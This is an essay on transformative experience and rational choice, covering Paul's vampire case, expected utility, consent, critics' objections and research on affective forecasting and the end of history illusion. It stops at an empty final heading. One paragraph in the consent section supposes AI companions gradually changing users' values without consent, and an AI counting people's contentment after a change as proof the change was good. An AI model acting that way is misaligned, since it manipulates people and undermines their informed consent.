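# Transformative experience and consenting to become someone with different values

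## What is a transformative experience?

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about most. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term its present meaning in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The usual examples are having a first child, emigrating, going to war and converting to a religion. The subject belongs mainly to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, but philosophers have since applied it to medical ethics and the theory of punishment.

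Paul's best-known case is about becoming a vampire. In *Vampires and life decisions* (2014), a post for Oxford University Press, Paul asks the reader to imagine having only one chance to do so. A painless bite would give the reader great strength and speed, new senses and permanent elegance, but the reader would have to live on animal blood, avoid sunlight and sleep in a coffin. The reader's friends have all become vampires already. They love their new life and would not go back, but they cannot explain it to anyone who is still human.

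The case is puzzling for two reasons. First, a human cannot find out what a vampire's life is like without becoming one, so further research will not settle the matter. Refusing is no safer, since those who refuse never learn what they missed. Second, the bite changes the person who would judge the result. A human who finds blood disgusting may become a vampire who relishes it, and the two will disagree about whether the choice was good. The friends are also less helpful than they seem. Vampires have a reputation for manipulation, as Paul (2019) remarks in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, and the bite may itself have twisted the friends' desires. Their contentment could equally mean that they discovered a better life or that the bite made them content.

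### Two kinds of change

Paul defines transformative experience in two parts. An experience is *epistemically transformative* when it teaches a person what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. A first taste of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, does this but probably nothing more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. The taster learns a flavour and goes on living as before. Such choices are easy because anyone who dislikes Vegemite can stop eating it.

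An experience is *personally transformative* when it changes a person's core preferences, values or sense of self. This can happen without any new sensations. Another post for Oxford University Press, on major life decisions, borrows the playwright Alan Bennett's phrase "dreary safari" for the journey many people make from the political left to the right as they age. Someone who has made that journey wants different things for the world, but may be unable to name a day when anything unfamiliar happened.

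A transformative experience in the full sense does both. Parenthood is Paul's main example. People without children do not know what the bond with a child of their own is like, and forming it tends to rearrange their priorities. The novelist Zadie Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, calls the result a "strange admixture of terror, pain, and delight". Gaining a sense is a clearer case. Someone deaf from birth who receives a cochlear implant, a surgically implanted device that gives access to sound, learns what hearing is like and may also come to live among different people and care about different things. On Paul's account, learning what an experience is like commonly changes what a person wants, because it opens up further discoveries that alter their desires.

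Whether an experience is transformative depends on who has it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected that someone who had helped bring up a much younger sibling would already know a good deal about being a parent. Paul replied that parenthood might not be transformative for such a person, because the relevant change had happened earlier. This reply preserves the definition, but it leaves people unsure beforehand whether an experience will be transformative or merely major and uncertain.

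The definition also depends on the word "core", and so on a difference between preferences and values. A passing preference, such as wanting tea rather than coffee this afternoon, can reverse tomorrow without disturbing anything else. A value lasts longer, guides many separate choices, and forms part of how people describe themselves. People's attitudes towards their own preferences, which philosophers call second-order preferences, help to tell the two apart. In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had on becoming parents. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. A new taste for quiet evenings would have been a small matter. The story is hard because he had disapproved of the kind of person who has such tastes, and then lost the disapproval too. Ullmann-Margalit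 does not say whether he chose rightly. She asks instead, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

Psychological research by Molouki and colleagues in 2020, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, supports an earlier finding that people regard moral character and personality as most central to who they are. Participants also saw a change as more drastic when it was unwelcome, apparently because people expect their future selves to improve. The feeling that "I would no longer be me" therefore partly reflects dislike of the change, which makes it an unreliable measure of how large the change is.

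### Mary, and what experience teaches

The most famous illustration of the claim that some knowledge requires experience comes from *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982). Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision. Frank Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees something red. He concluded that physicalism, the doctrine that all correct information is physical information, must be false. The argument has prompted more than a thousand papers, according to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine. As that title indicates, Jackson later accepted physicalism.

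Paul's argument needs a much weaker claim than Jackson's, namely that no lecture could have told Mary what red looks like. David Lewis, a committed physicalist, accepted this claim. In a 1981 talk, which he developed into *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like is having an ability rather than possessing a fact. His *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) describes a machine that stores and reasons about whatever information it receives, and also makes a template of any pattern it encounters so that it can recognise the pattern next time. A full description of an unfamiliar pattern gives the machine information but no template, which it can get only through exposure to the pattern. Humans may be built in much the same way.

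Lewis's list of abilities includes predicting one's own behaviour by imagining a situation. People who have tasted Vegemite can tell whether they would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream, while people who haven't must guess. The puzzle about choice therefore doesn't depend on the dispute about physicalism, because newcomers can't make this prediction by imagining the experience, whether they lack a fact or an ability. However, Mary's ignorance of colour is total, and it is unclear how closely a prospective parent resembles her.

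### What a rational choice needs

Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. On a scale from 0 to 10, they value a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with an unneeded umbrella at 6, a walk in the rain with the umbrella at 4, and a soaking at 0.

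Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8

Leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0

The umbrella wins. With a chance of rain below one half it would lose.

The calculation needs a list of options, the outcomes each might lead to, and a probability and a value for every outcome. Paul's challenge concerns the values, whereas most discussion of uncertainty concerns the probabilities. She focuses on *subjective value*, which *Transformative Experience* (Villiger 2024), a survey of the debate, describes as the part of an outcome's value that comes from what it is like to live through it. Paul argues that if nobody can know in advance what that is like, the calculation lacks one of the numbers it needs.

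A change of values causes a different problem, which arises even when every number is known. Suppose that getting soaked turned people into lovers of rain, who rate being soaked at 8. By the walker's present ratings, taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility, 4.8 to 4.0. If the calculation instead uses the rating the walker will give the soaking afterward, leaving the umbrella at home comes out ahead, 8.8 to 4.8. Only that rating has changed. Expected utility theory takes values as given and has no rule for choosing between the walker's present and later values. In a review of *Transformative Experience*, Krister Bykvist (2015) considered this the more serious of the two problems and doubted that ignorance of how a future life would feel is much of a problem by itself.

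### Opting, converting and drifting

The suspicion that decision theory fails for the largest choices predates Paul's book. In *Opting*, the essay that preceded *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but breaks down for the very small and the very large. In the smallest decisions, such as taking one of several identical sweets from a bowl, a person has no reason to prefer any option and simply picks. She called the largest decisions *opting*.

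Someone who opts faces a choice that is likely to abruptly transform the core of their beliefs and desires. The choice is irrevocable, or reversible only with prohibitive sacrifice. The person knows both of these things. The rejected alternative keeps what Ullmann-Margalit called a shadow presence, because the person continues to measure their life against it. Her examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne for love, the biblical Ruth following her mother-in-law to Bethlehem, and a young person with the talent to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician.

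The requirement of awareness distinguishes opting from two similar kinds of change. A person who *converts* knows that their life is about to change but feels compelled, without believing that they have a real choice, and afterwards looks back on the old life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that Tolstoy was a convert in this sense when he went to live among the peasants. Heine and Mahler became Christians to remove a barrier to their careers, which is closer to an ordinary decision, so the outward act alone does not show whether someone has converted in this sense.

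A person who *drifts* knows they are making decisions but does not see that any of them is big. They can see only in retrospect that a series of small steps determined the course of their life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people sliding into marriages and careers and reported a study of lawbreakers who never decided on a life of crime. She adds drug addiction as another example.

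Her practical advice for those who must opt is to break the decision into smaller steps, such as living together before marrying or teaching abroad for a term before emigrating. This can look just like drifting from the outside, but it differs in that the person knows where the steps lead and can still turn back.

Ullmann-Margalit had also noticed that people who opt cannot predict what their new outlook will feel like. Villiger credits Paul with working out how this ignorance is connected to the change of self, and with arguing that the two together pose a distinctive problem for choice.

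### Consent

When someone else offers the change or carries it out, the chooser's consent matters too. The most familiar account of valid consent comes from medicine. According to the NHS's *Consent to treatment*, the decision must be voluntary, meaning that the person makes it themselves, without pressure from staff, friends or family. It must be informed, so the person must be told the benefits, the risks, the alternatives and what will happen without treatment. The person must also have capacity, which means they can understand this information and use it to decide.

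A change of values makes the second condition the hardest to meet. A vampire could honestly tell a recruit about the diet, the sleeping arrangements and what proportion of converts are satisfied, and would still leave out what being a vampire is like and how little the recruit may later care about the sun. A change of values can also make capacity harder to establish, though less obviously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* divides capacity into the abilities to express a choice, understand, reason and appreciate. Appreciation requires that the facts mean something to the person whose life they concern. A person of sound mind may be unable to appreciate the facts because they lack the experience that would give those facts meaning.

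Voluntariness is less of a problem, since a choice can lead to new values and still be free. The behaviour of the people making the offer can threaten voluntariness, and the enthusiastic friends in Paul's story come close to the kind of pressure that the NHS rules out. The NHS also lets patients withdraw consent at any point before a procedure. That safeguard is weaker when values change gradually, because the change may remove the concerns that would have led the person to withdraw.

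All this becomes a practical matter when an AI system offers such changes. The same system may create the experience, describe it beforehand and advise the person whether to accept, which is Dracula's position in Paul's story. The changes could come about in several ways. Lewis allowed, in a parenthesis, that "artificial means" might produce the experience of tasting Vegemite in someone who had never tried it. An immersive world, a computer-generated environment in which a person can live for long periods, would produce new experiences artificially on a large scale. An AI companion, a system that people use as a friend or partner, is more likely to change someone gradually over many conversations, without anyone ever asking for consent. Material abundance could weaken priorities that people had formed around earning a living, without any unfamiliar sensation to mark the change.

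Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", which steers people towards one option while leaving the others open. Their proposed standard for designers is that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that when a choice is transformative, the later self's judgement cannot settle on its own whether the person is better off. The same objection would apply to an AI that measured its success by how satisfied people were afterwards, because it would treat anyone's contentment after becoming a vampire as evidence in favour of becoming one.

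## Can a person rationally choose an experience they cannot imagine?

People deciding whether to have a child usually try to picture what being a parent would be like for them, and then compare it with the life they have. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argued that nobody can decide rationally in this way. Two groups of critics, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, and Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, restated Paul's argument as numbered premises in order to show where it fails. Their two versions combine as follows:

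1. Some choices, including whether to have a child, may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for the person choosing.
2. People cannot know what such an experience is like until they have it.
3. People who do not know what an experience is like cannot rationally judge its subjective value.
4. Subjective value plays the central role in these choices.
5. People who cannot judge the value that plays the central role cannot rank their options, and so cannot choose between them rationally.

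Conclusion: these choices cannot be rational.

The conclusion applies to refusing as much as accepting. A person who cannot assign a value to parenthood cannot compare it with childlessness, whichever they then choose. Paul applies this to people who stay childless because they dislike other people's children or treasure their lazy weekends. They may be right that parenthood would have made them worse off, but on her view they would be right by luck. Some people who cannot have children grieve because they believe parenthood would have been the best life for them. Paul accepts the uncomfortable consequence that this response is not rational, though she adds that it is neither wrong nor blameworthy.

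Paul's argument doesn't rule out choosing rationally on other grounds. Couples once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm, and that could be rational even if they had no idea how it would feel. Pettigrew (2017) explains in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* that the argument also depends on a particular understanding of decision theory. Some theorists call a choice rational if it has the highest expected utility, whatever the reasoning behind it. On their view, someone who takes an umbrella only because Mary Poppins would have taken one chooses rationally if taking it has the highest expected utility. Others treat utilities as a summary of what a person already prefers. Paul's argument doesn't affect either view. It applies to people who try to decide by consulting how much they value each outcome. Most people want to do this when the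 decision is large, so these other versions of the theory won't help them much.

Decision theory has rules for people who know very little, including two that require no probabilities. A cautious person can follow *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. An optimist can follow *maximax*, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Paul imagines a diner in the American Midwest who uses maximin to pick a plain steak over an unusual seafood dish. The diner knows from experience how bad seafood can be. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it doesn't know how good or bad it could be, and so can't apply either rule. Harman suggested that the visitor could list "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as the possible outcomes. Paul replied that these labels leave out how intense the pleasure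 or disgust would be, and that the visitor can learn this only by tasting Vegemite.

Dougherty and colleagues object that if the argument were sound, almost no choice could be rational. Even accepting a first date carries a small chance of becoming a parent, an outcome whose value the person supposedly can't judge. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices, but none of the argument's five premises is limited to them. If people can rationally accept a date or try a new fruit, at least one premise must be false.

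### Similar experiences

Harman, Meena Krishnamurthy and Nathaniel Sharadin deny premise 2, at least for parenthood. Harman gives the example of someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling. Krishnamurthy argues more broadly that experiences of a similar type can teach people what having a child is like, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives babysitting and raising a cat as examples. Sharadin argues that new parents typically lose sleep and have less money, and that many people already know how both of these feel. Prospective parents can therefore form some idea of parenthood from experiences they have already had.

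Paul answers that looking after someone else's child teaches a person how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but not what it is like to create and raise a child of their own. Part of the difference is biological, since babysitting does not cause the hormonal changes that new parents undergo. She replies to Harman that such a person had already been transformed, which protects premise 2 by making it true by definition. Premise 1 is then open to doubt, because perhaps few prospective parents are as ignorant as Mary was in her black-and-white room.

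As Bykvist points out, Paul concedes in the afterword to her book that probably only some of the felt features of an experience affect its subjective value. If so, a prospective parent needs to be familiar only with those features. Someone who has gone without sleep and has loved and cared for a vulnerable person may know enough to roughly estimate the subjective value of parenthood, even though much about it would still surprise them.

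People seem to reason about new experiences from similar ones. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020), whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, modelled how people handle uncertainty about unfamiliar things and concluded that they can make informed decisions about trying them. In this model, experiences belong to a branching classification, and people estimate the value of a new one from its nearest familiar neighbours. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes, for example, can reasonably expect a yellow grape to taste much like them. Someone who has never eaten a grape could fall back on other fruit.

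A new kind of grape is an easy case because it closely resembles foods people already know, and a nasty one does no harm. The work supports the claim that people judge new experiences by similar ones, and makes it hard to believe that novelty alone prevents rational choice. But experiments on small choices cannot settle whether parenthood is as similar to any familiar experience as a green grape is to a yellow one.

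### How far imagination reaches

Amy Kind also denies premise 2, but on more general grounds. She argues that imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining an ordinary one. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time. Someone with a good enough imagination can gradually build from there to imagining having a child, perhaps with help from novels and other art. On this view, parenthood seems to require a special kind of knowledge only because it is so hard to imagine.

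Nomy Arpaly has a much lower opinion of the human imagination, which she calls "crappy". Most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. The fact is easy to understand once someone mentions it, and a new way of life is full of similar details that people don't think of beforehand. People also overrate their ability to imagine things. Arpaly gives the example of a family who cannot picture what a depressed relative describes and therefore do not believe it.

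Arpaly agrees with Kind that people can in principle imagine these experiences. But a couple deciding this year whether to have a child need a reliable estimate of what it would be like, and if Arpaly is right, their confidence in extrapolating from babysitting is poor evidence that they have done it correctly. They would do better to believe people who have had children.

### The mystery box

Dougherty and colleagues accept that some experiences are unknowable in advance. They deny premise 3, the step from not knowing what an experience is like to not being able to judge its value. Their main example is a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which later writers call the mystery box. Customers go in and have an experience so rare that almost certainly none of them has had it before. Thousands have tried it, and every one says they greatly valued it. Entry is free. Mary hears about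 the closet from a flyer and has no idea what happens inside. But she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in, and it would be rational for her to go.

The same reasoning works for bad experiences. Most people do not know what extreme torture is like, but they would be right to refuse a couple of dollars to undergo it. People can also learn whether an experience is good or bad by observation, as well as from testimony. Anyone watching a dog race along a beach with its tail wagging can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Comparison with similar experiences helps too. If Mary reads that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, and she has disliked anchovies, parmesan and soy sauce, she has good reason to expect to dislike it.

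A person can sometimes rationally choose an experience they cannot imagine because the alternative is so bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Rachel McKinnon made this point about gender transition. Before transitioning, many trans people suffer severe depression and are at risk of suicide. They may not know exactly what life afterwards will be like, but they know enough about their present life to choose rationally.

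In *Transformative Choice* (2015), Paul replied that people who choose in these ways are not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. In a later symposium on her book, Paul (2019) similarly wrote that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother does not give her knowledge of what being a mother will be like. That is true, but premise 3 is the stronger claim that without this knowledge she cannot judge the value at all, and the mystery box shows that she can. Paul conceded to Dougherty and colleagues that trusting the customers' reports can be rational in such a case. She said the special difficulty comes when people who have had the same experience disagree widely about its value.

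Reports about an unfamiliar experience often disagree. Mary might read in a guidebook that many people regard the durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, as a delicacy, while a minority find it disgusting. A friend calls it the king of fruits, and her prison guards think it nothing special. She has plenty of evidence but no obvious way to combine it. Dougherty and colleagues agree that this is a real problem for decision theory, but they deny that it has anything to do with transformation. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is very hard to say how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

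### Treating one's own tastes as uncertain

Paul's critics therefore need a way to use mixed reports. Pettigrew supplied one in *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015), proposing that people treat uncertainty about their own utilities like uncertainty about the weather, by listing the possibilities and giving each a probability. A prospective parent's list would include "I become a parent and value it highly" and "I become a parent and value it little". Each possibility has its own utility, so no value is missing. The prospective parent still has to estimate how probable each possibility is, but can gather evidence about that without knowing how parenthood feels.

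Pettigrew imagines a survey in which 70 percent of people in the chooser's population give their new life a high utility and 30 percent give it a low one. Suppose the chooser's present life is worth 10, and the new life is worth 20 if it suits them and −5 if it does not.

Accepting: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−5) = 12.5

Refusing: 10

Accepting has the higher expected utility, and this holds as long as the new life has more than a 60 percent chance of suiting the chooser. If the evidence is too messy to show whether the chance is above or below 60 percent, the chooser can't tell which option has the higher expected utility.

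The result also depends on how bad the bad cases are. If a new life that does not suit the chooser were worth −20, the expected utility of accepting would drop to 8 and refusing would be better. In another invented example, Pettigrew supposes that 10 percent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. Most of these parents value parenthood positively, yet the expected utility is −0.8. A survey that counted only satisfied and dissatisfied parents would not show this. Paul's remark about Vegemite was therefore partly right, since "delicious" and "disgusting" are not enough without some idea of how strongly people feel. But people can report how strongly they feel, so the chooser can learn about intensity from others to some extent. Evidence is needed to determine how accurate such reports are and how well they apply to someone else.

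Sarah Moss has defended Paul's conclusion in a different way. Suppose half of the people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural, a common form of pain relief, do. Moss argues that a pregnant woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural does not know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50 percent until she can rule out declining one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Moss thinks that prospective parents may be in the same position, because they can't tell which of their traits will matter.

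Pettigrew rejects this defence, partly because it abandons much of what made Paul's argument distinctive. The objection seems right. A patient reading the survival rates for a familiar operation may also belong to some unusual group without knowing it, and that problem has nothing to do with what an experience is like. Moss's reason for being careful with statistics about large decisions applies equally to all other statistics.

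### Whose values are in the calculation?

Paul accepts that a person can draw up Pettigrew's longer list and attach probabilities to it, but she objects to where those probabilities come from. When people choose between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, they remember both flavours, imagine eating each and notice which they want. The calculation that gave 12.5 used nothing from the chooser's own memory or imagination. The 70 percent, the 20 and the −5 all describe how other people responded to their own lives.

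Paul would not call a choice made like this *authentic*. People choose authentically when they choose from their own point of view, after assessing what they themselves care about. Paul takes the idea from existentialism and, in a passage that Pettigrew quotes, warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". As Villiger explains her requirement, even someone who miraculously knew the correct value of an outcome would not be choosing authentically unless they had reached that value by imagining the outcome.

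Paul illustrates the loss with Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy. Sally learns that people who remain childless tend to be better off, and decides against having a child for that reason alone. Another woman, Anne, has always expected motherhood to make her miserable, but has a child because in her case the figures show that parents tend to be better off. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. She thinks Sally and Anne face a dilemma, because they can decide rationally only by ignoring their own feelings about having a child.

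Her critics think she has misdescribed these women. Bykvist distinguishes two possible Sallys. One wants a child because she believes it will make her happy, learns that it probably won't, and changes her mind. She is still pursuing her own happiness, but with better information about how to get it. The other has no view of her own and stays childless because a social scientist told her to. Only the second has handed control of her life to someone else. Dougherty and colleagues similarly distinguish two meanings of "first-personal". People can decide by imagining their own future, or with the aim of satisfying their own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, which people can do while relying on testimony.

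Pettigrew tests this by supposing the chooser learns that everyone in the survey has drastically different tastes from the chooser's in every other part of life. The chooser would then stop relying on the survey, but someone merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to stop. The chooser therefore uses the survey as evidence about themselves, much as people take up exercise because it improved the health of others.

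Paul's strict requirement also creates a problem for her own example. Khan (2021), as reported by Villiger, observes that Paul's accounts of rational and authentic preferences both assume that people can imagine the outcomes. But according to premise 2, Sally cannot imagine having a child of her own. Her original wish for one would then be no more authentic than her later decision not to have one, so the survey could not have made her less authentic.

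People who rely on a survey to choose a future know only that they will probably like it, while people who can imagine that future can see what they would like about it. Many would regret having to make the largest decisions of their lives without being able to see this. That is a reason to find such choices unsatisfying, but it does not make them irrational.

### Where the argument still holds

Reuter and Messerli deny premise 4, that subjective value plays the central role. They describe a woman deciding whether to have a child who gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what having a baby would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, so on that factor having one scores 1 and not having one scores 0. The options are financially equal, so each scores 0.5 on money. These two factors give having a child a total of 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not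 having one a total of 0.175. The third factor, which she cannot know, can add at most 0.25 to either total, so remaining childless can reach only 0.425. She can therefore rank her options without knowing the value that Paul says she needs.

Paul answers that the unknown value might swamp everything else. Living with a child could turn out to be so wonderful, or so terrible, that money and her partner's wishes hardly mattered. The model excludes this possibility because it caps the experience's contribution at a quarter of the decision. Villiger agrees with Paul on this point. Paul also notes that a known value can swamp the unknown one. If the Australian tourist industry paid foreigners a large reward for trying Vegemite, they could rationally take the money whatever the Vegemite tasted like. She doubts that anything could outweigh the unknown value in this way when the choice is about having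 a child.

Researchers can investigate how many people put subjective value first. In a series of studies, Reuter and Messerli found that what an outcome would be like was only one of many considerations in transformative decisions, and often a minor one. This counts directly against Paul's claim that premise 4 describes how people in wealthy Western societies approach such choices.

Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017). They argue that the problem does arise for one type of person, someone who puts what an experience is like above every other consideration. Villiger's survey calls such people "texture fetishists". An ordinary person wants to know whether they will enjoy durian, and can ask others who have tried it. Someone who cares about the exact felt quality of the taste, apart from whether they will like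 it, cannot learn this from reports of other people's enjoyment. In an earlier review, Bykvist argued that this is a strange way to value anything. Few people would think that an intensely bitter taste was good for someone who found it disgusting.

As a general claim, the argument fails at premise 3. In the mystery box case, people can clearly judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like, and Pettigrew's method lets them do so even when the reports disagree. Premise 2 is also doubtful for parenthood, because prospective parents have some relevant experience, can partly imagine the rest, and can ask a great many parents. Their evidence may be too mixed to yield a confident answer, but that is an ordinary difficulty. A change in the values by which they judge the result is a deeper difficulty that better information would not remove.

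Gaining a new sense is a harder case than parenthood. Someone deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant has no earlier experience of sound to compare it with or to help them imagine it. Premise 2 holds for them about as firmly as it does for Mary. They can still ask people who were born deaf and now have implants, and observe how those people live, so a rational choice remains possible if the reports are good enough. The first person to acquire a sense that no human had ever had would have no one to ask or observe. They might have other good reasons to accept or refuse, but they could only guess at the value of the experience itself.

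## Can other people's reports or an AI predict what someone will come to value?

People deciding whether to have a child can imagine being a parent, ask parents, or ask an AI system. Psychologists have tested imagination most thoroughly. They call a prediction of one's own future feelings an *affective forecast*. In a typical study, people in one group predict how happy they will be after an event, such as a football match or a medical diagnosis. People in another group report how happy they are after it, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the forecasting error.

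Many of these studies found that people overestimate how much events will affect them, a tendency known as the *impact bias*. They expect to suffer longer after a break-up, be happier with a higher income and enjoy their holidays more than they actually do. *Using emotion to guide decisions*, a paper on emotional forecasts, gives two reasons. People looking forward to a beach holiday picture the sunset and leave out the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. People also don't anticipate how quickly they will get used to what has happened.

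Part of the bias may come from the way researchers ask the question. In a meta-analysis, Levine and colleagues found that people forecast their feelings about an event more accurately than their feelings in general. A supporter whose team has lost may be as disappointed about the match as she predicted, but still say she is fairly happy because she is thinking about dinner.

People predict how they will feel on ordinary days quite accurately. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 people in Australia predict each evening how they would feel the next day, then asked them nine times a day how they felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants overestimated their pleasant feelings by about 3 points and their unpleasant ones by about 6. Forecasts for a whole week were less accurate, and overestimated unpleasant feelings by 16 points.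 In another study, each morning 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to. On a five-point scale, these events upset them 0.16 points less than they had expected.

Paul's argument is about experiences unlike anything in a person's past. If she is right, people should predict their feelings about these experiences less accurately than about others. In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) tested this by sorting the studies in Levine's meta-analysis into four on transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 on other experiences, with 4,104. The average error was almost identical, at 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the others.

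Mathony and Messerli overstate their result when they conclude that it falsifies Paul's main argument. Four studies cannot represent everything from parenthood to emigration. The statistical test also appears to have treated the participants as independent, although everyone in a study faced the same kind of event and answered the same questions. The studies measured happiness, but someone might correctly predict being about as happy after having a child as before without foreseeing that they would stop caring about their career.

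### The end of history illusion

Other research tests whether people foresee changes in what they care about. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 adults, most of them recruited through a television programme's website. In the part about values, 2,717 people rated how important ten values, such as success and security, were to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the rest gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years' time. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds looking ahead and 40-year-olds looking back described the same decade of life.

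People expected their values to change less than the older group remembered theirs changing. The gap was smaller among older people but persisted past the age of 50. Personality and tastes followed the same pattern, and the mistake could lead people to overpay. In a further study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

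To check whether the 40-year-olds had exaggerated how much they had changed, Quoidbach and colleagues used a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, with 1 meaning no change. Agreement was 0.52 in the survey, 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. People therefore remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The researchers had no such check for values.

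Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed the same people over time rather than relying on memory. In one group, 155 students rated their personality and values, predicted their ratings for a year later, and rated themselves again after that year. Another 203 did the same over four months in which they left college. Participants generally changed more than they had predicted, and they were especially bad at foreseeing decline. In the first group, people whose personality scores fell lost 12 points on average, though they had predicted a gain of almost 4. Those whose scores rose gained 13 points, though they had predicted 8.

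Some of this may be measurement error. People who answer a question slightly differently on two days seem to have changed, but this day-to-day variation doesn't affect a prediction made in the same sitting as the first rating. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires in the second group. Of all their measures, only the more reliable questionnaire departed from the general pattern, which suggests that better measurement would shrink the illusion.

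Life satisfaction has caused the sharpest disagreement, with two teams drawing opposite conclusions from the same long-running American survey. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people's satisfaction changed more over ten years than they had predicted. They noted that a population's average can stay the same while each person's satisfaction rises and falls. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied that the direction of change matters. People in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, and people over 70 expected too much decline. Only 36 percent of the sample expected too little change, while 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent expected too much. The two findings are compatible. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person predicted a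 change of 0.82 points and experienced one of 0.97, so the illusion exists in these data but is slight.

The gap between remembered and expected change also varies between cultures. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. The Psychologist reports that Haas and Omura also found cultural differences among about 5,000 Japanese and American adults.

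People can even be wrong about whether they have come to value something more or less. Over 13 years, participants in *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* came to care more about a partner's status and resources, but believed they had come to care less. So a parent giving advice may know how they feel now but misdescribe how their priorities have changed.

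People also seem to underestimate how much others change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants thought personality changed less than nearly everything else. Surveys of 166,971 people in four countries showed that it changes about as much as income, health and life satisfaction, and often more. A friend who says "you'll never be happy in the countryside" may be underestimating how much the listener will change, just as the listener does.

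### Asking someone who has been there

Disability is the best-known case of outsiders misjudging a life. People without a disability tend to expect that a serious one would make them miserable, but many disabled people rate their lives much higher than those expectations would suggest. The two causes of the impact bias explain some of the gap. A sighted person who imagines going blind thinks about what they could no longer do, while someone who has been blind for ten years spends most of the day thinking about work, meals and friends. They also learned to get around long ago.

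A change of values may explain some of the remaining gap in ratings. A keen climber who loses the use of her legs may come to care less about climbing and more about music. If so, she sincerely rates her life highly, which she failed to predict. But she may have been right beforehand that she would lose much of what she valued at the time. So the gap alone doesn't show that the outsider was wrong about everything.

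Another person's experience may be a better guide than imagination. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this in 2009 with five-minute speed dates. Some women saw a man's photograph and read his profile, then predicted how much they would enjoy meeting him. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and they predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, about how people would react to a peer's judgement of them, had the same result. Participants still believed the photograph and profile would be the better guide.

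These experiments support Dougherty and colleagues' mystery box argument that people can judge an experience from reports without being able to imagine it. They also suggest that people will be reluctant to do so. But the participants were students at the same university, who probably had similar tastes. A speed date also doesn't usually change anyone's values, whereas parents who report on parenthood have changed since they were childless.

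### Whose reports, and on what scale?

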